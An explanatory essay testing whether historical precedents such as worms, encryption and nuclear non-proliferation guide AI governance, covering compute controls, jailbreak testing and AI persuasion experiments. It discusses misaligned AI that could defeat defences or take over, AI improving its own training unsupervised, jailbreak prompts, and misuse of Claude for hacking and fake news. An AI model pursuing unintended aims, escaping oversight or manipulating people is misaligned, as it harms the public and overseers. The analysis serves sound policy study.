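# When lessons from past dangerous technologies fail for advanced AI

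## How societies adapted to earlier dangerous technologies, and the dispute over AI

Societal adaptation to a dangerous technology is the process of learning to live with it after it has spread. As societies adapted to cars, explosives and computer networks, drivers, police forces, engineers and legislators changed how they behaved, and the harm usually fell, though it seldom vanished. Many proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) are based on the assumption that the same thing will happen again. Critics of these proposals think AI differs from earlier technologies in ways that make this history a poor guide, and parts of their argument are older than today's AI systems.

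*Diffusion* is the spread of a technology or capability to many users, including some whom nobody supervises. *Adaptation* means changes in society that reduce the harm from a capability without changing the capability or who has it. A society's *resilience* is its capacity to withstand harm, recover from it and adapt. Usage varies a little. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) equates resilience with the capacity to adapt, and counts a capability as diffused once various users can get hold of it. Other authors reserve "diffusion" for the slower process of people and firms adopting a technology for regular use. The difference matters because a criminal can misuse a capability as soon as he has access to it, even if few people use it regularly.

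### The path from a capability to its harm

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability (*development*), and it becomes available to others (*diffusion*). Someone then uses it in a way that could cause harm (*use*). That use causes a first harmful event (*initial harm*), which leads to further losses of life, money or security (*impact*).

The running example is spear phishing, which means sending deceptive emails tailored to particular recipients. The use occurs when a criminal has a general-purpose AI model write such emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when the emails work and the criminal gets into confidential files. The impact comes later, when he sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it.

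Developers and governments can intervene at the first two stages. A company can decline to build a capability, train its model to refuse certain requests, or release the model to a few users at a time. Adaptation means accepting that the capability exists and will spread, and using one kind of measure at each of the remaining three stages.

*Avoidance* makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer can keep its staff's names and addresses private, and the state can threaten phishers with prison. The threat counts as avoidance because it can deter phishers before they send any emails, even though prison itself comes after the damage. *Defence* lowers the odds that the emails succeed once they arrive. The company trains its staff, installs software that flags suspect messages, and lets an employee open the most sensitive files only with a colleague's approval. *Remedy* limits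 the harm after the thief has the files. The company might have planted false documents among the real ones. The buyer also needs the engineers' unwritten know-how, so the government might make it less tempting for them to go and work for him.

Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway. With AI, one argument for preparing is that the cost of a given capability falls. By one estimate, OpenAI needed at least $4.6 million of computing to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the firm Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. As more organisations can afford a capability, controlling all of them becomes harder and less desirable. Restrictions also block legitimate uses, since a model that refuses questions about virology refuses medical students as well as terrorists.

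Adaptation does not replace control at the source, and Bernardi and colleagues do not claim that it does. It also takes time, because a society has to notice a risk, choose a response, put it in place and check whether it works. Serious measures against smoking came decades after its harm was widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues worry about AI in particular because it changes quickly and because a danger left unchecked even briefly may do irreversible damage.

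### Six precedents

A *precedent* here is a past technology whose history serves as a guide to AI. Six come up often or illustrate the range.

| Technology | Harm | What reduced it | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamite | Terrorist bombings | Police surveillance; licences to make and sell explosives | Bomb-making instructions circulate freely; the surveillance powers stayed |
| Cars | Deaths and injuries, many of them among pedestrians | Speed limits, safety campaigns, airbags | Crashes still kill people every day |
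| Firearms | Homicide, suicide, accidents | Licensing, background checks and safe storage, where the law requires them | Guns last for decades, and many circulate outside the law |
| Computer worms | Disabled machines and networks, at a cost of billions of dollars | Faster repair of flaws, automated testing, safer operating systems | Schools, hospitals and small agencies still lack good defences |
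| Strong encryption | Criminal messages that police cannot read | Very little; governments gave up most restrictions | Police access to private messages |
| Consumer drones | Collisions, smuggling, improvised weapons | Flight rules, registration, pilot certificates | Operators who ignore the rules |

The response to worms, programs that copy themselves from computer to computer, comes closest to adaptation in the strict sense. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan describe it in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Defenders succeeded because software companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at distributing fixes, not because anyone restricted access to computers or the internet. They acknowledge that before this worked, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Kapoor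 and Narayanan think government help with security might have prevented some of that harm.

The record for cars is longer. Collisions with pedestrians in the United Kingdom rose and later fell, and Bernardi and colleagues attribute the decline to speed limits, road safety campaigns and more cautious pedestrians. They also count airbags as adaptation, because an airbag changes the car but not its speed or who owns it. In the early decades of the car, hardly anyone held manufacturers responsible for safety.

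Encryption fits the pattern badly. The US government feared that criminals would communicate in ways it could not monitor, so it imposed export controls, proposed a back door for its own use and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid most of this, and online banking and commerce came to rely on encryption. The feared harm remained, and society in effect decided to accept it for the sake of the benefits.

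Kapoor and Narayanan cite dynamite, by contrast, as a case in which the public accepted more state power, since bombings helped to drive the growth of surveillance by the FBI, the US federal police. They do not show that the surveillance reduced the bombings. Their drone example is also weak evidence about safety, because they cite the US flight rules of 2016 for providing legal clarity that sped up the drone business.

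Societies have limited the spread of some dangerous technologies as well as adapting to them. Licences for guns and explosives, for example, restrict who may have them. Anyone who cites these precedents in favour of resilience and against restriction should say which part of each record supports their argument.

### Joy's warning and the reply

In April 2000, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published the best-known statement of the fear that a new technology might escape this pattern. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) compared the weapons of the twentieth century with three technologies that he expected to shape the twenty-first: genetic engineering, robotics, and nanotechnology, the building of devices molecule by molecule. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and secret information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended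 to require large programmes, but the new technologies would require only knowledge. Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and expected it to empower "extreme individuals", whereas the older weapons had empowered states.

He thought self-replication increased the danger, because an engineered organism or a robot might copy itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Companies also controlled the work, and they had strong commercial reasons to continue.

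Joy considered defence and rejected it. Eric Drexler, a leading theorist of nanotechnology, had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny devices that would hunt down dangerous ones. Joy answered that such a shield might attack the biosphere itself. He thought defences would either come too late or be as dangerous as the threats themselves. The only alternative he saw was *relinquishment*, a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies and to forgo certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which international conventions on biological and chemical weapons later extended. He conceded that enforcing anything similar on commercial laboratories would require inspection on an unprecedented scale and some loss of privacy. But he thought waiting was unsafe, because a society that puts off doing the right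 thing until the end may lose the chance to do it.

*Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001) argues that Joy described technology as running out of control and overlooked the social forces that restrain it. The paper attributes this error to tunnel vision, in which a forecaster extends the line of a technology and ignores everything around it. In 1940 a physicist promised household power from uranium, and as late as 1974 experts expected some 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century. About 100 were running when Brown and Duguid wrote. Genetically modified crops also seemed unstoppable until consumers, regulators and protesters intervened. One company earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions of dollars when the maize contaminated other crops.

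They had a more specific answer on self-replication. They argued that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, which people can change. Sanitation removed conditions that infectious diseases need to spread. Computer users can disconnect a machine, and the network that spreads a virus also distributes the cure and helps investigators find the source. Where existing institutions fail, societies can invent new ones, as the United States did in the early twentieth century and again after the atomic bomb.

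Brown and Duguid wanted people to put as much energy into new institutions as into technology, and they hoped that Joy would prove wrong because people had listened to him. They also feared overreaction, pointing out that Thomas Malthus's forecast that population would outrun food had been used to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

Brown and Duguid's reply to Joy is stronger on extinction than on the lone attacker. They took his main fear to be technology escaping control rather than people using it maliciously, and they granted that people might do savage things to one another with the new tools. Neither side forecast well. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost any product, was quite likely within twenty years, but it has not come. Brown and Duguid wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the linguistic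 competence of a five-year-old, a claim that is no longer plausible given recent chatbots.

### Is AI a normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can and should keep control of AI as a tool, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor. They expect large economic effects to take decades. Electric dynamos took nearly forty years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

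Narayanan and Kapoor argue that models lack the context to recognise misuse, which is harm that a person intentionally uses AI to cause. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether the sender is a marketer or a phisher, so training it to refuse will block too much or stop too little. They think the better defences are downstream of the model, in mail filters, browsers, operating systems and staff training, and for biological weapons in checks on who buys the materials. They also oppose *nonproliferation*, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands. They argue that the know-how is already widespread and that relying on a few models creates single points of failure, as when a series of worms in the 2000s exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows.

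They are least worried about *misalignment*, an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developer or user did not intend. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the risk to be zero. They also expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. In slides hosted by the World Bank, Narayanan writes of the world's preparedness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

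The 2026 essay concedes that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Slow diffusion therefore supports Kapoor and Narayanan's economic forecast but not their confidence about misuse, which depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do and whether governments invest in resilience. They call the US government's record on that investment underwhelming, but still prefer such investment to restriction, which they think could delay the spread of a capability by a few months at most.

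The AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of AI development, disputes most of this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025). The group expected AI to enter a loop of improving itself within two to ten years, and then to be able to overcome the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. They also think the boldest adopters set the pace, rather than the most careful. Narayanan and Kapoor point to hospitals' trouble with a tool for predicting sepsis, while their critics cite a study in which 76 per cent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The two sides partly measure different things. Narayanan and Kapoor report that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The critics reply that hours are the wrong measure, because an official can take a policy from a chatbot in one sitting.

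Their deeper objection concerns downstream defence. A mail filter works against ordinary criminals because they have modest resources and the user can be sure the filter is not plotting against him. An intelligence service cannot assume that its opponents have modest resources or that its own staff are not working against it, so it worries a great deal about loyalty. On this view, a misaligned AI system far more capable than people would be like the intelligence service's opponents, and if the defender's own AI were also misaligned, there would be no defence. The AI Futures Project authors accept oversight and monitoring as a way to gain time while AI remains near human ability. But they reject treating a risk as small because nobody can yet put a firm number on it, a mistake they say many people made about COVID-19 in early 2020.

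They nonetheless describe Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies". Both camps want companies to disclose more about their systems, and they both support whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. They disagree about measures that would help in the future one camp expects but do harm in the future the other expects. The clearest example is the release of *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the learned parameters (the weights) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously favour such releases because they spread the means of defence and prevent a few companies from holding all the power. They acknowledge that the same policy might make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they advise governments to be ready to change course.

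## How to test whether a past lesson applies to AI

Both sides of the dispute over AI argue from history, and both can find cases that support them. Policymakers faced the same problem long before AI. According to a Rockefeller Foundation essay on metaphors for AI, the 1965 debate over Vietnam inside Lyndon Johnson's administration came down to which earlier crisis Vietnam resembled.

Legal scholar Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, collects 55 comparisons for AI. Some describe what AI is or how it works, and others describe how people relate to it, what they use it for or what side effects it has. Different comparisons favour different policies. Someone who thinks of AI as a product will turn to product safety law, while someone who thinks of it as a strategic asset like nuclear weapons will worry about races between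 states. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime described as a "beast" were more likely to recommend law-and-order policies than people who read about it described as a "virus", although most people in both groups favoured such policies.

Maas thinks no metaphor is strictly wrong, only more or less suited to a purpose, and he wants policymakers to ask what each one hides. But using a precedent to justify a policy involves a claim about cause and effect, and that claim can be wrong. For example, publishing software flaws has usually helped defenders because they could repair the flaws. Publishing dangerous AI research may not help them because, as Maas points out, AI may exploit social weaknesses that are much harder to repair.

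### Four steps and nine questions

Anyone who wants to rely on a precedent can check it in four steps.

1. **State the lesson as a causal claim.** "We learned to live with computer worms" is too vague to test. "Worms did less damage once software companies could send repairs to most machines quickly" is specific enough.
2. **List the conditions that made the claim true.** A *condition* is a fact about the past case without which its lesson would not have worked. With worms, some company had to be able to write the repair, and the owners of the machines had to install it.
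3. **Check each condition for a specified kind of AI system.** A company that runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once. It cannot do that for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers.
4. **Decide whether the lesson holds, needs changing or fails.** It holds if the conditions are still present. It needs changing if something else could do the work of a missing condition, and it fails if nothing could.

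The third step is easy to skip because the word "AI" covers so many systems. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and did not choose one model for all AI. He thinks an international regime like the nuclear one might suit AI that could do broad harm, is expensive to acquire and depends on physical assets that inspectors can monitor. AI that poses minimal risks might need only looser governance, like the internet's. For AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain, he suggests drawing on genetic engineering, where scientists agreed to pause some of their own experiments. He is wary of the encryption model because it relied on controlling software.

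If a lesson fails this test, the precedent gives no reason to expect the policy to work. There may be other reasons to expect it to, so failing the test does not imply disaster.

Nine conditions recur in the histories of dynamite, cars, firearms, worms, encryption and drones. As questions about a past technology, they are:

1. Did the harm stay in one domain, such as roads or computer networks?
2. Were few people both able and willing to cause mass harm with it?
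3. Did the technology do what its user wanted?
4. Was there someone to punish when it did harm?
5. Was there time to respond before the harm became severe?
6. Did incidents teach people how to prevent the next one?
7. Did defence get cheaper as fast as attack?
8. Could anyone withdraw the technology once it was in use?
9. Was the worst single incident survivable?

None of these technologies gets a yes to every question. For example, nobody could withdraw all the guns in circulation, but a society can survive the worst that one gunman does. One favourable condition can therefore make up for the lack of another, so it is more useful to find out which conditions a particular lesson relied on than to count the yes answers.

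### The uranium bottleneck

Nuclear non-proliferation, the effort to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons, is the obvious precedent for limiting how many actors have dangerous AI. In the 1960s American policymakers expected it to fail, and President Kennedy warned that as many as 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s. Vermeer notes that only ten states have ever acquired it, although dozens could have, and that one of them, South Africa, dismantled its weapons.

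Stated as a causal claim, the lesson from nuclear weapons is that controls slowed their spread because every bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, and few states could produce either without being noticed. Secrecy does not explain the slow spread. The United States made it illegal to share atomic know-how with other countries in 1946, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Governments later concentrated on things they could monitor, such as weapons tests, missiles and, above all, enriched uranium and plutonium.

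This claim depends on several conditions. Bomb-makers had no substitute for fissile material, and making it required large plants that outsiders might detect. The amount needed for a bomb did not shrink to almost nothing. Each new bomb also needed its own supply, so copying a blueprint was not enough to build another. Together, these conditions kept the number of people who could build a bomb very small.

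In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner imagines what would happen if one of these conditions disappeared. In her scenario, a small nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. At first governments could keep watching large stocks and advanced facilities. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would intrude on more people every year and prevent less. Toner argues that AI, unlike nuclear technology, does develop this way, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling.

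In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI has a physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, since the know-how is already widespread. They also point out that the nuclear regime took decades of diplomacy and some military confrontation to build, but did not need rebuilding every few years. An AI regime might need to be rebuilt that often, because one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it.

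The advanced chips on which companies train their models are the best candidate for a bottleneck. Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that governments can control chips in a way they cannot control data and algorithms, because chips are physical and come from a concentrated supply chain. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) suggests that governments could restrict those machines much as they restrict uranium enrichment technology, but calls the parallel imperfect.

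How well chips work as a bottleneck depends on what governments want to prevent. Training a *frontier model*, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, may take hundreds of thousands of leading chips. Toner thinks export controls could limit how many organisations assemble that many, but are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and publishing a trained model's weights has no nuclear equivalent. Anyone who downloads the weights can skip the hardest part of the work.

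Controlling chips may still have some value even then. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers what someone would need to secretly automate certain kinds of AI research if they were banned. Under most plausible rules, they would need both the weights of a capable enough model and unmonitored chips.

Legal thresholds are a weaker tool. Some rules impose duties on developers who use more than a set amount of computing to train a model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists four ways around such a rule. A developer can improve an existing model with a little extra training, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or use the extra computing when the model answers questions. Maas cites earlier thresholds, which the United States set in the 1990s for exports of high-performance computers, as rules that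 treated a fast-moving technology as far too static.

The uranium lesson therefore needs changing if the goal is to limit how many organisations train frontier models, which controls on chips can do for as long as that training needs enormous clusters. It fails if the goal is to prevent a given dangerous capability from spreading indefinitely, because chip controls can only delay that.

### What the nuclear comparison can still offer

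Many researchers use the nuclear comparison without expecting to copy nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. These works cover the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Among the differences these researchers stress are that software is intangible, AI progresses quickly, private companies dominate the field, and it is hard to verify what anyone is doing.

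Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even without close similarity. It provides a vocabulary for deterrence and stability. It makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, because serious people once proposed that an international body should control all dangerous nuclear activity. It also provides warnings. Toby Ord, one of the researchers in the review, studied Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. He concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.

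The review also describes a political condition for nuclear control, in addition to the physics of uranium. The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan of 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to keep other states from getting nuclear weapons. If they are right, even a perfect bottleneck in chips would not be enough to control AI without a similar shared interest.

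Hatz concludes that the nuclear comparison has clear scholarly value, but her sample can't fully support that. She included only works that engaged with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI, which leaves out many people who think the comparison is a waste of time. Her distinction between uses is still helpful, because a precedent that fails the four-step test can be a good source of warnings and vocabulary even though it isn't evidence that a policy will work.

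### Four mistakes in applying the test

Almost any technology looks manageable if the list of precedents includes only those that societies brought under control. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) argues that history contains no true rupture, since societies eventually absorbed every great upheaval into new institutions. He counts the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases between the Americas and the rest of the world after 1492, as an upheaval that states and markets absorbed, but many peoples of the Americas did not survive it.

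The lesson drawn from genetic engineering depends on which episode is chosen. In the 1970s, laboratories worldwide voluntarily paused certain experiments with recombined DNA until participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. In 2018, a Chinese scientist announced that he had created the first babies from edited embryos. He had broken his country's regulations, and Vermeer notes that other researchers knew and did not stop him. Anyone who cites the first episode as a model for AI ought to explain why the second turned out differently. It is safest to choose precedents for their resemblance to AI before looking at how they ended.

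People also compare today's AI with a precedent as it stood after decades of work. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, dates from 1957, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first bombs. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as AI's does to policymakers today. AI's lack of inspectors and treaties is therefore a weak objection to the comparison, because nuclear technology lacked them too in 1946. But comparing the two at the same age is not reassuring either, since it raises the question of whether the world could safely wait as long for an AI treaty as it did for the nuclear one.

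A third mistake is to treat a difference of degree as a difference of kind. Encryption software was also intangible and easy to copy, so neither property makes AI unique. *AI Is Much More Evolutionary Than Revolutionary*, an essay from ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally favours innovation, argues that AI differs from earlier technologies only in degree. The mathematics of neural networks goes back to the 1940s and machine learning to the 1950s, and the recent gains came mostly from more data and cheaper computing. ITIF concludes that evolving rules and practices will manage AI's risks as they managed those of earlier technologies.

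That conclusion doesn't follow. Toner's shrinking uranium changes only by degree, yet the controls eventually stop working. The long history of neural networks also doesn't show whether attackers are few or whether there is time to respond. It's more useful to ask at what level a condition stops holding and how close AI is to that level. Makrehchi suggests watching for signs such as harm growing faster than oversight, or AI systems materially improving their own training without human supervision. There may also be differences of kind. Toner notes that people have long experience with new tools in the wrong hands but none with machines more capable than themselves, so she is much less confident that adaptation would work against an AI takeover.

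The last mistake is to confuse present systems with predicted ones. ITIF answers fears about future AI partly by pointing out that AI cannot fix plumbing and that almost every complex field still needs human oversight. Those are facts about AI in 2025, but the fears are about later systems. The reverse mistake is to conclude that mail filters are useless against a criminal with today's chatbot because a superintelligent system could defeat every safeguard. Anyone who argues from precedent should specify which system they mean and as of what date, and anyone who relies on the argument should check whether it still applies when a more capable system appears.

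## Technologies with one kind of harm, and AI with many

Cars do most of their harm on roads, so a government that wants fewer road deaths knows whom to put in charge, which experts to hire and what to count. A single regulator can't pass the problem to another department, and its officials can use what they learn from one bad rule to write the next. Crash engineers build on each other's work. The annual number of deaths provides a rough check on new rules. If it falls after a new speed limit, the limit probably helped, and if it doesn't, officials can try something else. Car safety still took decades to improve, but the people working on it could tell whether they were making progress.

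Consumer drones already fit this condition poorly, because people use them for smuggling and as improvised weapons, and also fly them into things by accident. Flight rules and pilot certificates help prevent collisions but do little to stop people from flying phones to prison inmates. The problem is much greater for AI, which can cause many more kinds of harm.

### One improvement, several dangers

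General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, so a company that improves one of these models may increase several dangers without meaning to. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique that developers have used a great deal recently, in which a model uses more computing power to work through intermediate steps before giving a final answer. This brought particularly large gains on complex problems in mathematics, software engineering and science. A developer who only wants a better programming assistant can therefore end up with a model that is also better at finding security flaws and planning laboratory work.

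Defences against different dangers don't improve together. Repairing a hospital's software doesn't stop a company from selling synthetic DNA without checking its customers. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan propose separate programmes for hacking and biological threats. For hacking, they want rewards for reporting software flaws, and not only flaws in technology companies' products, as well as AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. For biology, they want suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, governments to track dangerous materials, and trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help.

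Other dangers need different measures. The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity* reports that European Union rules have required clear labels on AI-generated text, images and video since August 2026, and that the UN Secretary-General wants countries to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Each of these efforts needs its own laws, budget and experts.

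Developers' own safeguards are a partial exception, because developers can build them into the same model as the capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of the company's most capable released model against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused most of them, whether they concerned biology, violence or hacking, and OpenAI credits a single training programme. Half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in that training. Generality therefore gives control at the source an advantage that adaptation won't reliably have, since one company can protect several domains at once.

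### Five adaptations at once

Suppose a government can adapt to two major threats a decade, and AI creates five at once: hacking, biological weapons, mass persuasion, fraud and autonomous weapons. If the government deals with them one at a time, each takes five years and the last defence is ready after 25. The order matters a great deal, because a country might be able to wait that long for a defence against fraud, but perhaps not for one against biological weapons.

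Working on all five in parallel could make things better or worse, depending on why the government manages only two a decade. If it is short of staff and money, dividing them five ways slows each project to a fifth of the speed. All five defences then arrive in year 25, which is worse than building them one at a time. But if most of each project's five years is spent waiting for trial results or for old equipment to wear out, five separate teams can all finish in year five.

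Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose each adaptation takes a year in the legislature, which can handle only one at a time, and then four years at a specialised agency. The defences would arrive one a year, from year five to year nine.

| How the government arranges the work | First defence ready | Last defence ready | Years without a defence, added up over the five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
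| In turn | Year 5 | Year 25 | 75 |
| In parallel, sharing the same staff and money | Year 25 | Year 25 | 125 |
| In parallel, with separate staff and money | Year 5 | Year 5 | 25 |
| In parallel, but queuing for the legislature | Year 5 | Year 9 | 35 |

These numbers are illustrative and assume that no sixth danger appears. If AI produced a new danger every three years, a government that dealt with dangers one at a time would fall further behind each decade, while one limited only by its legislature would keep up.

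Kapoor and Narayanan's account of the United States suggests that competition for the legislature's time is a serious problem. For resilience to work, they think, the federal government has to pass laws, allocate money, coordinate its agencies and get information quickly to the people who need it. They blame its weakness at these tasks on veto points and procedures that have accumulated over decades. More money would pay for more biologists and security engineers, but they would all still have to wait for the same Congress to act.

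### Evidence from hacking, biology and persuasion

OpenAI and Anthropic both test new models against thresholds for dangerous capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra is the first model the company has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. OpenAI based its decision partly on tests in which Astra broke through the defences of a browser and an operating system, although Irregular, an outside testing company, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

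Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1 for help with making known weapons, and CB-2 for help with making new ones. In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. A month earlier it had concluded that a stronger model, Mythos 5, was also below CB-2, but called this a "much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Mythos 5 was also the best model at hacking that Anthropic had evaluated, so the company had to worry about cyberattacks as well as chemical and biological weapons.

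Both companies set their own thresholds and judge their own models, and outsiders see only part of the evidence. MCNAIR independently reviewed the public evidence on a later model, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic also placed below CB-2. MCNAIR pointed out that this conclusion depends heavily on tests that take a lot of human work. As far as MCNAIR knows, Anthropic last introduced an automated test for CB-2 in May 2026.

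People are already misusing one family of models, Anthropic's Claude, in several domains. According to The Straits Times's summary of a threat report that Anthropic published in September 2026, one group of hackers used Claude against about 50 organisations, and developers in Russia used it to write software for a swarm of attack drones. A French advertising agency used it to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and some researchers used it to try to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily. The results varied widely. The fake news sites attracted little genuine interest, and RAND concluded in 2025 that turning a chatbot's advice into a biological weapon would still take expertise and laboratory skill.

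Persuasion has little in common with hacking or biology, so it is a good test of how far the problem extends. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments in which persuaders tried to change the views of 6,923 people over 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with a persuader, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat. The AI persuaders were general-purpose models, including versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, that were told to persuade by providing information.

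AI changed people's views by 8.2 percentage points more than randomly recruited members of the public did, 5.6 more than the top performers in a persuasion tournament, and 5.9 more than professional canvassers. It also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters chose the topics, were each paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

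Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They narrowed the gap, but the AI remained about four points ahead. It lost this lead only when the researchers limited it to the debaters' speed and length. It normally replied within a second and wrote nearly 300 words, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted fairly well how much people changed their minds, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

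In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, they gave about 21 pence more after talking to AI and about 7 pence more after talking to professional fundraisers.

Most of this faded. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When participants made a new donation decision after about four and a half months, the researchers detected no effect. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked to a stranger for a median of 14 minutes, more attention than a political campaign could easily get from voters. The experiments are strong evidence that AI can out-argue experts in writing, but much weaker evidence that it can swing an election.

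They also show how specialised a defence would have to be. Limiting how much a chatbot can write in a political conversation might reduce its advantage but would do nothing about hacking. Europe's labels may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

### Uneven progress

AI's dangers don't all grow at the same speed. Bengio and colleagues call AI's abilities "jagged", since a model that answers expert questions in science may fail to count the objects in a picture. Astra is uneven even within biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that Astra set a record on one of its tests, scored about the same as OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on a test about human pathogens (65.9 per cent), and did worse than Sol on a third (61.6 per cent against 67.6). Astra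 improved a lot at hacking, solving 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges, compared with Sol's 34. It also got better at debugging OpenAI's research experiments, but not enough to reach the score that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability in AI self-improvement.

Some of the unevenness seems to be deliberate. Opus 5 rivals Anthropic's stronger models on many practical tasks but is weaker at hacking and biology. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes this partly to Anthropic avoiding the relevant training. If so, a developer can make a model more useful without raising every danger equally. This only helps if other developers make the same choice.

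### Electricity, computing and the internet

The main objection to treating generality as a special problem with AI is that electricity, computing and the internet were also general-purpose technologies, and societies coped with them.

Electricity is the least helpful of these comparisons. A better power station made every electrical device cheaper to run, but someone still had to invent, build and sell each device. It did not by itself make anyone better at forgery, for example. The dangers of electricity itself, mainly shocks and fires, were much the same everywhere, so fuses and wiring rules worked in both homes and factories.

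Computing is closer to AI, because faster chips helped weapon designers and code-breakers as well as accountants. But each new use needed its own program, which took skill and time to write, so there was a delay between a general improvement and any particular danger. AI shortens that delay. For example, Hackenburg and colleagues made Claude Opus 4.6 a better fundraiser than the professionals by giving it written instructions.

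The internet best supports the objection. Within a short period it brought computer worms, bomb-making instructions and new ways for criminals to communicate, and different people worked on each. Software companies dealt with the worms. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Feinstein introduced a bill to make it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online, but the version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Courts and presidents settled the argument over encryption. Societies can evidently adapt to several dangers at once without putting one authority in charge of them all.

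But only the response to worms removed much of the danger. Societies mostly decided to accept the risks of bomb-making instructions and encryption, which is reasonable only when a society could withstand the resulting harm.

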